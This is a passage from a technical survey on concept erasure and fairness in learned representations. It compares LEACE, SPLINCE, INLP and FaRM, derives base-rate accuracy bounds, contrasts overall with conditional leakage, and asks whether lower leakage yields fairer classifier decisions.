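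Task accuracy and leakage fall together when a method removes information that the task classifier was using, and rise together when the encoder learns features that help with the task and also reveal the attribute. Skewed data encourages the encoder to learn such features, and fine-tuning can too. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi fine-tuned BERT on sentiment, its F1 score rose from 63.9 to 76.9, while the probe's F1 score for race rose from 10.9 to 18.4 points above the majority baseline. The diverse adversaries raised accuracy and reduced leakage because dialect had been a misleading cue. The enlarged adversary lowered accuracy and increased leakage, so its loss of accuracy came from failed training rather than a trade-off.

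### The unavoidable cost

Some errors are unavoidable if the two groups have different base rates, where a group's base rate is the share of its members who belong to the positive class. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a lower bound on these errors in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

Suppose a representation reveals nothing about a person's group. Any classifier that uses only this representation must then label the same share of both groups positive. Call that share r and the two base rates b₁ and b₂. The proof has three steps:

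1. A share b₁ of the first group is positive, but the classifier labels a share r positive. It must therefore be wrong about at least |b₁ − r| of the group.
2. For the same reason, it must be wrong about at least |b₂ − r| of the second group.
3. The distances from r to b₁ and from r to b₂ add up to at least the distance between b₁ and b₂, whatever r is.

The two error rates therefore satisfy:

error₁ + error₂ ≥ |b₁ − b₂|

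For example, suppose the groups are the same size and have base rates of 80% and 20%. Their error rates must sum to at least 60%, so the average error rate is at least 30% and accuracy cannot exceed 70%. The bound doesn't determine how the errors are split between the groups. A classifier could reach 70% accuracy by labelling half of each group positive, with a 30% error rate in both. It could also reach 70% by labelling 80% of each group positive, with no errors in the first group and a 60% error rate in the second.

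Conversely, as with the skewed tweets earlier, a perfect task classifier would reveal the group with 80% accuracy. Zhao and Gordon also proved a version of the bound for partial leakage. For these base rates and equal groups, it gives:

highest possible accuracy = 70% + (leakage − 50%)

Here, leakage means the accuracy of the best possible probe on data with the same 80/20 pattern. If leakage is 56%, for example, task accuracy can be at most 76%.

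The bound sets a minimum for total error, not for the accuracy lost to debiasing, so a classifier whose error already exceeds that minimum may not need to lose any accuracy. For example, Zhao and Gordon used US census records to predict whether people earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. If predictions were independent of gender, the error rates for men and women would have to sum to at least 19.7%, but they already summed to 27.5% without debiasing.

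An adversary with a weight of 5 reduced the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions from 18.9 points to 3.2, while overall error rose from 15.7% to 16.6%. Raising the weight to 50 reduced the gap only slightly further, to 2.8 points, but increased the error to 20.1%. The different base rates did not make this last increase necessary, so the adversarial training probably caused it.

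The bound can also be too optimistic. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (Zamani, Changizi and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which zero leakage leaves no task information at all. Suppose each biography consists of one word, "surgeon" or "nurse", that the words are equally common, and that 30% of the surgeons and 70% of the nurses are women. If a signal computed from the word gives a probability q that the word is "surgeon", the probability that the person is a woman is 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q). Zero leakage requires this to equal the overall rate of 50%, which happens only if q is 50%, and then the signal carries no information about the occupation.

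Only 50% accuracy is possible here, although the base-rate bound would allow 80%. Allowing a little leakage raises this limit, since a signal that gives the right profession 60% of the time reveals gender with only 54% accuracy. Longer biographies also contain other clues to gender, which an encoder can use to offset the link between profession and gender.

### FaRM with and without task labels

In Elazar and Goldberg's balanced tweets, race and sentiment were unrelated, so the base-rate bound was zero. Adversarial training still lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Such losses depend on the method and the information available to it, as FaRM's results with BERT illustrate.

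| Data and attribute | Task labels | Task score | Leakage above the majority baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies, gender | No | 80.9 → 55.8 (accuracy) | 45.7 → 1.7 (accuracy) |
| Biographies, gender | Yes | 99.9 → 99.9 (F1) | 8.3 → 7.4 (F1) |
| Sentiment tweets, race | Yes | 76.9 → 73.2 (F1) | 18.4 → 0.2 (F1) |
| Mention tweets, race | Yes | 81.7 → 78.8 (F1) | 28.7 → 0.3 (F1) |
| PAN16 mentions, gender | Yes | 89.7 → 88.7 (F1) | 15.1 → 0.0 (F1) |

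When FaRM had task labels, it removed hardly any gender information from the biographies, so there was little reason for the profession score to fall. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi conclude that the labels let FaRM debias the biographies without losing profession performance, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The results with and without labels use different metrics, and FaRM fine-tuned BERT only when it had the labels.

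They suggest that profession accuracy fell to 55.8% without profession labels because gender and profession are correlated, but the correlation can't explain most of the loss. The conditional autoencoder described earlier didn't use profession labels either, and it reduced gender accuracy on BERT's vectors to about 56%, almost as low as FaRM did, while keeping profession accuracy at about 74%.

On the tweets, FaRM with task labels lowered task accuracy by 1.0 to 3.7 points and appeared to remove nearly all the leakage. Akbari and colleagues later used stronger probes, which predicted race at least 12 points above chance after FaRM, so the lost accuracy came with less protection than the table suggests.

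### When the task and the attribute share a direction

Linear erasure can reduce accuracy if the direction it removes also contains task information. In an invented example, the first number in each biography's vector is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and the second is 1 for a surgeon and −1 for a nurse. Four in five surgeons are men, and four in five nurses are women. The women's average vector is (1, −0.6) and the men's is (−1, 0.6), so the direction between the averages depends on profession as well as gender.

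| Biography | Share | Original | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman, surgeon | 10% | (1, 1) | (0, 1.6) | (−1.5, 2.5) |
| Man, surgeon | 40% | (−1, 1) | (0, 0.4) | (−0.38, 0.63) |
| Woman, nurse | 40% | (1, −1) | (0, −0.4) | (0.38, −0.63) |
| Man, nurse | 10% | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.6) | (1.5, −2.5) |

In the original vectors, surgeons and nurses are 2 apart in the second number. After LEACE, the male surgeons and female nurses, who make up 80% of the biographies, are only 0.8 apart. Real vectors scatter around such points, so a classifier would confuse these two groups more often.

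He and colleagues measured this effect on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, and 11% of those without one did. LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUROC for the task from 0.907 to 0.731. Collapsed lungs became harder to detect in patients with a tube than in those without one, much as male surgeons did in the example.

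A neural network's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the task information was still in the vectors, but in a form that a linear classifier could not use. The loss also depends on how strongly the task and attribute are associated. On the face photographs, it was concentrated in the most strongly associated pairs. He and colleagues could predict much of it from the original vectors, so researchers can estimate the loss before they erase anything.

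### SPLINCE

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduced SPLINCE (also spelled SPLICE) to protect task information during erasure. SPLINCE removes the vectors' covariance with the attribute and keeps their covariance with the task label unchanged. Among all linear functions that do this, it chooses the one that changes the vectors least on average. It requires that the task and attribute don't share exactly the same direction.

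In the example, both methods keep only the number 0.6x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the original values. LEACE places it on the second axis, while SPLINCE places it on a slanted line and makes the vectors about 1.8 times as long. A linear classifier trained on either method's vectors can learn the same rule by adjusting its weights.

Holstege and colleagues proved that if two projections remove the same subspace, linear classifiers retrained after either projection make identical predictions, provided that training has a unique optimum and no regularisation (a penalty on large weights). SPLINCE and LEACE remove the same subspace, so SPLINCE has no accuracy advantage over LEACE under these conditions.

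The predictions can differ if training uses regularisation, because SPLINCE's longer vectors in the example need smaller weights, which lowers the penalty. The predictions can also differ if the classifier keeps its old weights, as is usual with a large language model.

Holstege and colleagues tested the regularised case by predicting whether a biography described a professor. They varied the correlation between gender and profession in the training data and removed it from the test data. At the strongest setting, where gender matched the profession label in 90% of biographies, LEACE left 7% of the squared length of the covariance between the representations and the profession label. SPLINCE preserved all of it by design. As the correlation grew, SPLINCE outperformed LEACE in both overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession.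 With very weak regularisation, the difference disappeared, consistent with the theorem.

SPLINCE's advantage also disappeared on the full set of 28 professions. Accuracy after retraining was 81.6% with either method, the same as without erasure. Holstege and colleagues suggest that gender and profession are too weakly related in this set for the choice of method to matter. SPLINCE is therefore most useful when the association is strong and the classifier is regularised or frozen.

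In a test of frozen language models, the model predicted "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The plumber wanted that". The aim was to remove stereotypes about professions while keeping factual information about gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 3 8B, a one-point rise in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" by 19.0 before erasure, by 7.7 after LEACE and by 13.4 after SPLINCE. Both methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes. In Llama 2 7B, however, SPLINCE increased the factual effect from 15.7 to 24.3, so preserving a covariance does not guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same.

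### Removing too much, or fitting to too little data

Some methods change the vectors more than they need to. In *Null It Out* (2020), INLP used 300 linear classifiers to remove gender from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, and accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. LEACE would have removed only one direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors with a single projection that removes the difference between the group means. The single projection protected similarly well against linear probes and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

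Larger changes aren't always harmful, though. *Null It Out* found that INLP raised the correlation between word-vector similarity and human judgements of similarity from 0.373 to 0.489.

Tasks and attributes can also share words. *Null It Out* examined how INLP changed a profession classifier based on word counts. The words whose weights changed most included "mr.", "ms.", "his" and "her", and some that seemed unrelated to gender. On average, gendered words changed only 1.23 times as much as the whole vocabulary, so INLP affected many other words too.

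A small sample makes such side effects more likely, because the eraser may remove a chance pattern instead of the attribute. For two equal groups and rescaled vectors, the squared error in the estimated difference between group means is roughly 4d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of labelled texts. With 768 dimensions, this is about 0.03 for 100,000 texts but 3.1 for 1,000. If the true means are two standard deviations apart, their squared distance is 4, so with 1,000 texts more than 40% of the estimated squared distance would be noise. Removing one poorly estimated direction may do little harm, but INLP can remove hundreds of directions.

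### When removing the attribute raises accuracy

If most happy training tweets are in African-American English, a classifier can use dialect as a shortcut for predicting happiness. The shortcut works on test tweets that follow the same pattern but fails on those that break it, such as happy tweets in Standard American English. Removing dialect therefore tends to lower accuracy on tweets that follow the pattern and raise it on those that break it. The overall effect depends on how common each is in the test data:

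change in accuracy = (1 − s) · gain − s · loss

Here s is the share of test tweets that follow the pattern, "loss" is the drop in accuracy on them, and "gain" is the rise in accuracy on the rest. Removal raises overall accuracy on a balanced test set if the gain is larger than the loss, but on an 80/20 test set the gain has to be more than four times the loss.

The table applies this to Han and colleagues' diverse adversaries and to INLP in *Null It Out*. Both experiments used DeepMoji and training tweets with an 80/20 skew.

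| Method | Follow the pattern | Break the pattern | 80/20 test | Balanced test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 87.5% | 55.7% | 81.1% | 71.6% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 78.7% | 70.3% | 77.0% | 74.5% |
| No INLP | 93% | 48% | 84% | 70.5% |
| INLP | 70% | 55% | 67% | 62.5% |

Han and colleagues measured the adversaries' accuracy on balanced tweets. The 84% and 67% for INLP come from *Null It Out*. The accuracy it reports without INLP rose from 76% to 84% as the skew increased, which suggests that its test tweets were skewed too. The other figures are estimates from the published TPR gaps, assuming that the gap is the same for happy and sad tweets.

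The adversaries raised accuracy by 2.9 points on balanced tweets, but would have lowered it by about 4 points on skewed ones. Whether the same debiasing looks helpful or harmful would therefore depend on the test data a paper used. INLP lowered accuracy on both, by 17 points on skewed tweets and about 8 on balanced ones. The skew in the test data explains about half of the 17-point drop, but INLP must also have removed information about sentiment.

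Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's results support these estimates. In their version of the INLP experiment, accuracy was 71.9% before erasure and 64.5% after. These figures are within two points of the estimates for balanced tweets. Accuracy without erasure also fell as the training skew increased, which is what we would expect if the test tweets were balanced.

The appropriate test set depends on how people will use the classifier. If future tweets will have the same skew, the skewed test gives the better estimate of accuracy. If the skew comes from how the data were collected, or from past discrimination that an employer wants to stop repeating, the balanced test is more informative.

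Removing leakage occasionally raises accuracy even when the test set isn't balanced. In *Null It Out*, INLP raised profession accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1% when biographies were represented by word counts, but lowered it with FastText and BERT. Word-count vectors have very many dimensions, so removing some may have reduced overfitting.

### Telling the cases apart

Removing leakage can lower or raise accuracy, depending mainly on whether the protected attribute predicts the task label in the training data and in the test data. If it predicts the label in both, removing it usually lowers accuracy, and some of that loss is unavoidable when the label's base rates differ enough between groups. If it predicts the label only in the training data, removing it can raise accuracy, provided that the text contains other evidence about the task and the method preserves it. If it predicts the label in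 neither, any substantial loss comes from the method or from limited data.

Papers should therefore report how many training and test examples have each combination of task label and attribute, so that readers can calculate the base-rate bound and check whether the original classifier's accuracy exceeded it. In the 80/20 example, a classifier that starts at 84% must lose at least 14 points if its predictions become fully independent of the group, while one that starts at 65% need not lose any.

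Accuracy for each of these combinations is even more useful, because readers can then calculate the result for any test balance instead of estimating it from TPR gaps. Papers should also state whether the task classifier was retrained after erasure, its type and how strongly it was regularised. On the full set of biographies, Holstege and colleagues found that SAL lowered profession accuracy from 81.3% to 78.4% when the classifier kept its old weights, but retraining removed almost all of the loss.

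## Which leakage should count when the attribute and the task are associated?

A vector that reveals that someone is a nurse also reveals that the person is probably a woman. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) describes a training set of 72,578 biographies in which 91% of the nurses and 15% of the surgeons are women. Its figures imply that always guessing the more common gender in each person's profession would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 54% by chance. A probe that predicts gender from the vectors with 63% accuracy may therefore be detecting only profession, which the vectors are supposed to contain.

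Overall leakage is a probe's score at predicting the protected attribute across all texts. It combines the information that the task label carries about the attribute with the information that the vector adds. Conditional leakage measures only what the vector adds, such as how well a probe can tell female nurses from male nurses. Elazar and Goldberg tested their probes on tweets in which race and sentiment were unrelated, so the task label carried no information about race, but in most real datasets the label carries some information about the protected attribute.

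### From dataset leakage to conditional leakage

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how well object labels predict gender in COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. Pictures with plates, for example, show women more often than men. They trained a classifier to predict the gender of the person in a picture from the labelled objects alone. Its accuracy, which they call dataset leakage, was 67.7%, where chance was 50%. Another classifier predicted gender from the output scores of an object-recognition model with 70.5% accuracy, which they call model leakage.

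The difference of 2.7 points understates what the model added, because the model made many mistakes, and random mistakes weaken the link between objects and gender. When Wang and colleagues randomly changed the true labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's, dataset leakage fell to 60.5%, about 10 points below model leakage. They then selected pictures so that each object appeared equally often with men and with women. Dataset leakage fell to 53.2%, but model leakage only to 63.2%. They suggest that models also pick up things nobody labelled, such as children in pictures of people cooking. Part of the difference may also arise because the classifier measuring model leakage received graded scores, while the one measuring dataset leakage received only yes-or-no labels.

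Wang and colleagues compared an attacker who has the labels with one who has the model's output. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, instead gave the task label to both attackers and the vector to only one of them:

gain = log₂ (accuracy with vector and label / accuracy with label alone)

Fundamental leakage is how accurately the task label alone predicts the protected attribute. It is called fundamental because anyone allowed to learn the label can predict the attribute that well. If the label were a profession that alone allowed 63% accuracy, and adding the vector raised accuracy to 90%, the gain would be 0.51 bits.

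They also proved that if no input determines its label with certainty, a useful representation always has a gain for some attribute, and that this gain is at least as large as the representation's advantage over guessing on the main task. The theorem doesn't identify the attribute, so hiding gender in particular may still be possible. In their experiments with face photographs, hiding one attribute through gradient reversal made others easier to recover.

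### The imputation ceiling and conditional AUROC

He and colleagues based a test for erased vectors on this distinction. The test uses AUROC, which for gender is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen woman above a randomly chosen man.

Suppose 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. Someone who knows only the professions can give every nurse a score of 1 and every surgeon a score of 0. In 64% of the pairs of a woman and a man, the woman is the nurse and the man is the surgeon, so the scores put them in the right order. In another 32% both have the same profession, and these ties count as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16, or 0.80. He and colleagues call this the imputation ceiling, because the attacker imputes the attribute from the task label. In general:

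imputation ceiling = ½ + |β|/2

Here β is the difference between the groups in the share of members with the positive task label, 0.6 in the example.

If the vectors contain no information about gender beyond what the profession gives, no attacker can exceed the ceiling. The attacker can order two people with the same profession correctly only half the time. For two people with different professions, the best it can do is rank every nurse above every surgeon, which requires only the label. An AUROC above the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage.

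An AUROC below the ceiling doesn't rule out leakage. The table again uses the four biographies from the shared-direction example, where four in five surgeons are men and four in five nurses are women. The last column is for task-conditional LEACE, He and colleagues' own method.

| Biography | Share | Original | After LEACE | After task-conditional LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman, surgeon | 10% | (1, 1) | (0, 1.6) | (−0.6, 1) |
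| Man, surgeon | 40% | (−1, 1) | (0, 0.4) | (−0.6, 1) |
| Woman, nurse | 40% | (1, −1) | (0, −0.4) | (0.6, −1) |
| Man, nurse | 10% | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.6) | (0.6, −1) |

After LEACE, only the second number varies. Among the surgeons and among the nurses, it is higher for the women than for the men, so an attacker who knows the profession can always tell who is a woman. But a linear attacker who doesn't know the profession reaches an AUROC of at most 0.64, well below the ceiling of 0.80.

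Conditional AUROC measures what the ceiling comparison can miss. The attacker receives the task label together with the vector, and only pairs with the same task label count:

conditional AUROC = Σ v(w) · AUROC(w)

AUROC(w) is the score among texts with task label w, and v(w) is that label's share of same-label pairs. In the example, the weighted average is 1 after LEACE. An average can hide a serious leak in one class, so He and colleagues also recommend reporting each class separately.

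In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) trained encoders for images and audio to hide an attribute. They compared attackers with a "label-only floor", the best accuracy possible from the task label alone. An attacker scoring above this floor shows that the vectors reveal more than the label does, but one scoring below it doesn't show that they reveal no more. In one test, the task was to tell whether a face was smiling and the attribute was gender. The floor was 58.0%, and an attacker with the vectors reached 54.8%. Eid and colleagues concluded that the vectors reveal no more about gender than the task prediction does. However, an attacker who saw only the task predictions reached 57.4%. The system computes those predictions from the vectors, so the attacker with the vectors must have missed information in them.

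In the October 2026 comparison, a probe predicted gender with 63% accuracy from LLaMA's biography codes after erasure, about what is possible from knowing only each person's profession. That figure doesn't show whether the codes also reveal gender among people in the same profession.

### Why the vectors cannot satisfy both conditions

LEACE makes vectors linearly guarded overall, which means that women and men have the same mean vector. Linear guardedness within each task class means that female and male nurses have the same mean, and so do female and male surgeons. He and colleagues proved that when the task and attribute are associated, vectors can't meet both conditions and keep a linear task signal. In the example, the proof goes as follows:

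1. Assume that the vectors are guarded within each profession. Call the mean of all nurses N and the mean of all surgeons S.
2. Since 80% of women are nurses, the women's overall mean is 0.8N + 0.2S. The men's is 0.2N + 0.8S.
3. The difference between these means is 0.6(N − S), or β(N − S) in general.
4. Overall guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since β is not zero, N must equal S.

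If N equals S, a linear predictor of the profession can't achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. Any method that achieves overall linear guardedness and keeps a linear task signal must therefore leave linear leakage within at least one class. This includes SPLINCE, which is designed to preserve the task signal. The base-rate bound on accuracy comes from the same difference between the groups.

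Nonlinear erasure has the same conflict. The same argument works with whole distributions in place of means, so a vector that is completely independent of gender but still helps to distinguish nurses from surgeons must contain information about gender within at least one of the professions.

The proof assumes two task classes, and the conflict is weaker with more classes. With 28 professions, overall and conditional guardedness together require only that a weighted sum of the profession means is zero. Each profession's weight is its share among women minus its share among men. This requirement is one equation for 28 means, so the vectors could satisfy it and still separate many professions.

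### Exclusive or

When the task and attribute are unrelated, overall and conditional guardedness don't conflict, but the first still doesn't guarantee the second. Suppose half the women and half the men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. Each person's vector is a single number, the exclusive-or of gender and profession, which is 1 for female surgeons and male nurses and 0 for everyone else. The number alone doesn't help predict gender, but anyone who also knows the profession can work out the gender exactly.

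The number is 1 for half of each gender, so no probe can recover gender from the number alone. But an attacker who knows that a person is a surgeon can use the number to determine that person's gender with certainty. The attacker has to learn the profession from elsewhere, such as a staff directory. If the vector also contained the profession, a nonlinear probe could combine the two, and the overall score would show the leak.

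### Task-conditional LEACE and the chest X-rays

The difference between women's and men's mean vectors is partly a difference between women and men in the same profession and partly a result of women and men having different professions. LEACE removes both parts, while task-conditional LEACE removes only the first. It uses the same formula as LEACE, but P covers the line between the group means within each of the two task classes, so it removes up to two directions instead of one. Fitting it requires both task and attribute labels, but applying it requires none, because the same function applies to every vector. Eid and colleagues' method has a separate function for each task class and needs a predicted label to choose between them.

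In the four-biography example, task-conditional LEACE gives all surgeons one vector and all nurses another. Conditional AUROC is then 0.5, while overall AUROC can reach the ceiling of 0.80. Ordinary LEACE would score better on a linear test of overall leakage, even though it reveals everyone's gender to an attacker who knows the profession.

He and colleagues tested both methods on image vectors, not text. Their main dataset is the chest X-rays described earlier, 19,237 images from a New Zealand hospital. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute is whether a chest tube is present. Because the two are strongly associated, the imputation ceiling is 0.886. They kept each patient's images in the same split and trained linear and neural attackers on vectors not used to fit the erasure methods.

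| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tube, overall | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, conditional | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, overall leakage was below the ceiling, so a comparison with the label alone would show no problem. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker still ranked a patient with a tube above one without a tube 77% of the time. Attackers trained on shuffled tube labels rarely exceeded 58%.

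Task-conditional LEACE recovered about three quarters of the performance that the linear classifier had lost under LEACE, with about the same conditional leakage. Part of this recovery could come from the classifier again using tubes as a shortcut. However, the classifier also did better than under LEACE on pairs of images without any tube, where AUROC was 0.886 before erasure, 0.808 after LEACE and 0.854 after task-conditional LEACE. LEACE had reduced the neural network's performance only slightly, so there was little to recover.

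Task-conditional LEACE is designed to remove conditional leakage, but it removed no more than LEACE did. One reason is that it only guards against linear attackers, and another is that only 170 images show a tube but no collapsed lung, too few to estimate the direction in that class well. In a further test, He and colleagues included the vectors to be released in the fitting data. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis then performed near chance within each class after task-conditional LEACE, with AUROCs of 0.502 and 0.483, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. The neural attacker's conditional AUROC was 0.655 after task-conditional LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE. With enough data from every combination of task and attribute, the method may therefore reduce conditional leakage as well.

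Another method made conditional leakage worse, raising the neural attacker's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944. This method, which an earlier paper had proposed for chest X-rays, subtracts from each vector the part that the protected attribute predicts. Most patients with tubes have a collapsed lung, so the method subtracts part of the collapsed-lung signal from everyone with a tube. This makes them easier to distinguish from other patients with the same diagnosis.

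These results come from one task and one attribute in one hospital's data. He and colleagues also explored the same images before they fixed their hypotheses, so the figures need confirmation on other data.

### Weaker effects on face photographs

The researchers set aside fresh data for a broader test on CelebA, with 85 pairs of facial attributes and four encoders. Conditional AUROC after LEACE was between 0.860 and 0.900. Most of the attribute information remained, as with the neural probe in the earlier CelebA comparison.

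But the choice between overall and conditional leakage hardly mattered. The two differed by about 0.003 on average, and by 0.008 to 0.010 in the most strongly associated third of pairs. Most of the attributes were only weakly related, so the task label gave little information about the protected attribute.

He and colleagues had also predicted that task-conditional LEACE would reduce the linear classifier's loss in AUROC on pairs of images that differ in the protected attribute. The average loss fell from between 0.011 and 0.014 to between 0.004 and 0.007, depending on the encoder. But the hypothesis failed because the p-values, after correction for the number of tests, were between 0.056 and 0.109, above the 0.05 threshold. The method removed about two thirds of the loss where the attribute and task were most strongly associated, and was very slightly worse than LEACE where the association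 was weakest. As predicted, conditional leakage was no higher than with LEACE. Task-conditional LEACE therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the association is strong.

### What is known about text

The proof applies to text vectors as well as image vectors, but the effect sizes may differ. The best evidence from text is Holstege and colleagues' experiment with professors' biographies, but it measured the loss of task information, not how well a probe could still recover gender among professors.

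Han, Baldwin and Cohn tried to remove conditional leakage during training. An ordinary adversary is trained to detect differences between groups across all the texts. Their adversary also receives the task label, and it has one layer that all classes share and a separate layer for each class, because the features that distinguish women from men may differ between nurses and surgeons.

Han and colleagues compared the fairest models that lost at most 5% in accuracy. On the Moji tweets, the new adversary reduced their measure of the TPR gap from 7.1 points to 4.8 and raised accuracy from 68.1% to 70.3%. On the biographies, with groups defined by both gender and wealth, the gap fell from 38.0 points to 36.3, and accuracy rose from 77.2% to 77.6%. Both reductions are smaller than the standard deviation of the ordinary adversary's results over five runs. They also didn't train a fresh probe within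 each class, so a lower TPR gap is only indirect evidence of lower conditional leakage.

### When overall leakage is the right measure

Conditional leakage assumes that the attacker knows the task label, or at least is allowed to know it. If someone steals the X-ray vectors without the diagnoses, overall leakage measures what they can infer about the protected attribute. LEACE protects better against this attacker than task-conditional LEACE, with an AUROC of 0.804 instead of 0.857.

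Information that the task label reveals about the attribute can also be harmful. In the face photographs that Stadler and colleagues used, the label "attractive" was correlated with gender, so people who agreed to have their attractiveness rated would also reveal something about their gender, perhaps without expecting to. Conditional leakage doesn't count this. It also takes the labels as given, even if they reflect past discrimination. If an employer's old decisions kept women out of management, a vector that predicts those decisions reveals gender through them, but a conditional test would not count this as leakage.

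The choice also depends on the kind of fairness someone wants. Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint*, express the two goals as mutual information, with Z for the representation, C for the attribute and T for the task label:

- I(Z; C) = 0, so the representation reveals nothing about the attribute. Any decisions based only on it then satisfy demographic parity, which requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group.
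- I(Z; C | T) = 0, so the representation reveals nothing more about the attribute once the task label is known. This corresponds to equalized odds, which requires decisions to be independent of the group among people with the same task label, and is closely related to equal opportunity.

Zamani and colleagues require the second condition exactly and also limit how far the representation can change the probabilities of the attribute's values. This would suit a hospital worried about both attackers who know the diagnosis and attackers who don't, but a strict limit on overall leakage also restricts how much the vectors can reveal about the task. Their solution assumes that the original data are related to the attribute only through the task label. Any representation computed from such data automatically satisfies the second condition, so the harder case, where biographies contain clues to gender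 besides the profession, remains open.

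## Does lower leakage make a model's decisions fairer?

Demographic parity requires a classifier to give each label to the same share of every group, whatever the correct labels are. Equal opportunity instead requires the same true positive rate (TPR) in every group, so a profession classifier has to recognise female surgeons as often as male ones. The original definition covers one favourable label, such as "hire". Debiasing research often uses many labels, such as 28 professions, so researchers calculate a TPR gap for each label and combine the gaps into one number.

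For example, suppose a classifier sorts the biographies of 100 women and 100 men into two professions:

| Group | Number | Classified correctly | TPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Female surgeons | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Male surgeons | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Female nurses | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Male nurses | 20 | 16 | 80% |

The TPR gap is 30 points for surgeons and 10 points for nurses. The usual way to combine them is the root mean square (RMS):

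RMS TPR gap = √( (1/K) Σ (TPR for women − TPR for men)² )

K is the number of classes, and the sum runs over all of them. Here the result is √((0.30² + 0.10²)/2), or 22.4 points. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the result is higher than the plain average of 20 points. Squaring also removes the sign, so the result doesn't show which group the classifier favours.

The same classifier labels 20 of the women as surgeons (12 surgeons and 8 nurses) and 76 of the men (72 surgeons and 4 nurses), a parity gap of 56 points. A classifier that made no errors would have no TPR gap but a parity gap of 60 points.

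### The argument from independence

If the vectors are independent of gender, any classifier that receives only the vector gives each label to the same share of women and men, a fact the base-rate bound also relied on. Zero leakage therefore guarantees demographic parity, which is one reason to expect low leakage to make decisions fairer.

If leakage is low but not zero, the parity gap is still limited. Suppose the groups are the same size and a classifier labels 60% of the women and 48% of the men as nurses. Someone who guesses "woman" for every predicted nurse and "man" for everyone else is right about 60% of the women and 52% of the men, or 56% overall. In general, a parity gap of g points lets someone guess gender with an accuracy of 50% + g/2. So if the best possible probe reaches 56%, no classifier can have a parity gap of more than 12 points. If it reaches 98%, the limit is 96 points,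 which rules out almost nothing. Since the best possible probe may do better than the one a paper used, the real limit is usually looser than the one calculated from the reported score.

Elazar and Goldberg extend the argument to equal opportunity in an appendix, but make a mistake. In their balanced data, half of each group's tweets are positive, so parity implies that the true positive rate plus the false positive rate is the same in both groups. They conclude that each rate is also the same in both groups, which doesn't follow.

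Suppose the data is balanced and each vector is a single number, 0 or 1. In the first group, it is 1 for 90% of the positive tweets and 10% of the negative ones. In the second group, it is 1 for 60% of the positive tweets and 40% of the negative ones. Half of each group's vectors are 1, so no probe can predict the group better than chance. But a classifier that treats 1 as positive is right 90% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second, with a TPR gap of 30 points in both classes. On balanced data, independence prevents a classifier from leaning towards one label for one group, but the classifier can still work worse for one group on every label.

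When base rates differ between groups, any useful two-class classifier with zero leakage must have a TPR gap. The appendix overlooks this too, because its proof uses the overall share of each label instead of the share within each group. In the example above, 80 of the 100 women and 20 of the 100 men are nurses. Suppose there is no TPR gap, so that in both groups the classifier labels a share t of the nurses and a share f of the surgeons as nurses. It then labels 0.8t + 0.2f of the women and 0.2t + 0.8f of the men as nurses. Parity requires these shares to be equal, which happens only if t equals f, and then the classifier can't distinguish nurses from surgeons.

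If the classifier instead labels 50 people in each group as nurses and makes as few mistakes as possible, it correctly labels 50 of the 80 female nurses and all 20 male nurses. The pattern is reversed for surgeons, so the RMS TPR gap is 37.5 points, well above the original classifier's 22.4 points. Zero conditional leakage, described in the previous section, does guarantee equal opportunity.

The argument also doesn't show how classifiers behave when leakage is high, because a profession classifier may ignore the gender information in its vectors.

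### Shen and colleagues' test

In 2022, Shen and colleagues directly tested whether lower leakage makes a model's decisions fairer. They compared eight ways of training a classifier, each with five runs, on the skewed Moji tweets and on Bias in Bios. For both datasets, they froze the original encoder and trained further layers on top of it. They measured leakage with a neural probe trained on the last hidden layer and defined fairness as 100 minus the RMS TPR gap.

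One of the eight is ordinary training, and two others, INLP and a set of three diverse adversaries, aim to remove the attribute from the vectors. FairBatch and EO-GLB target the decisions instead. FairBatch changes how often each group's examples appear in training, and EO-GLB changes how much those examples count. Gate gives the model the protected attribute directly, but trains it on balanced data so that it doesn't learn a misleading link between the attribute and the task.

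The last two are Shen and colleagues' own methods, which use contrastive learning. This technique moves the vectors of similar examples together and those of dissimilar examples apart. For text i in a training batch, the contrastive loss is:

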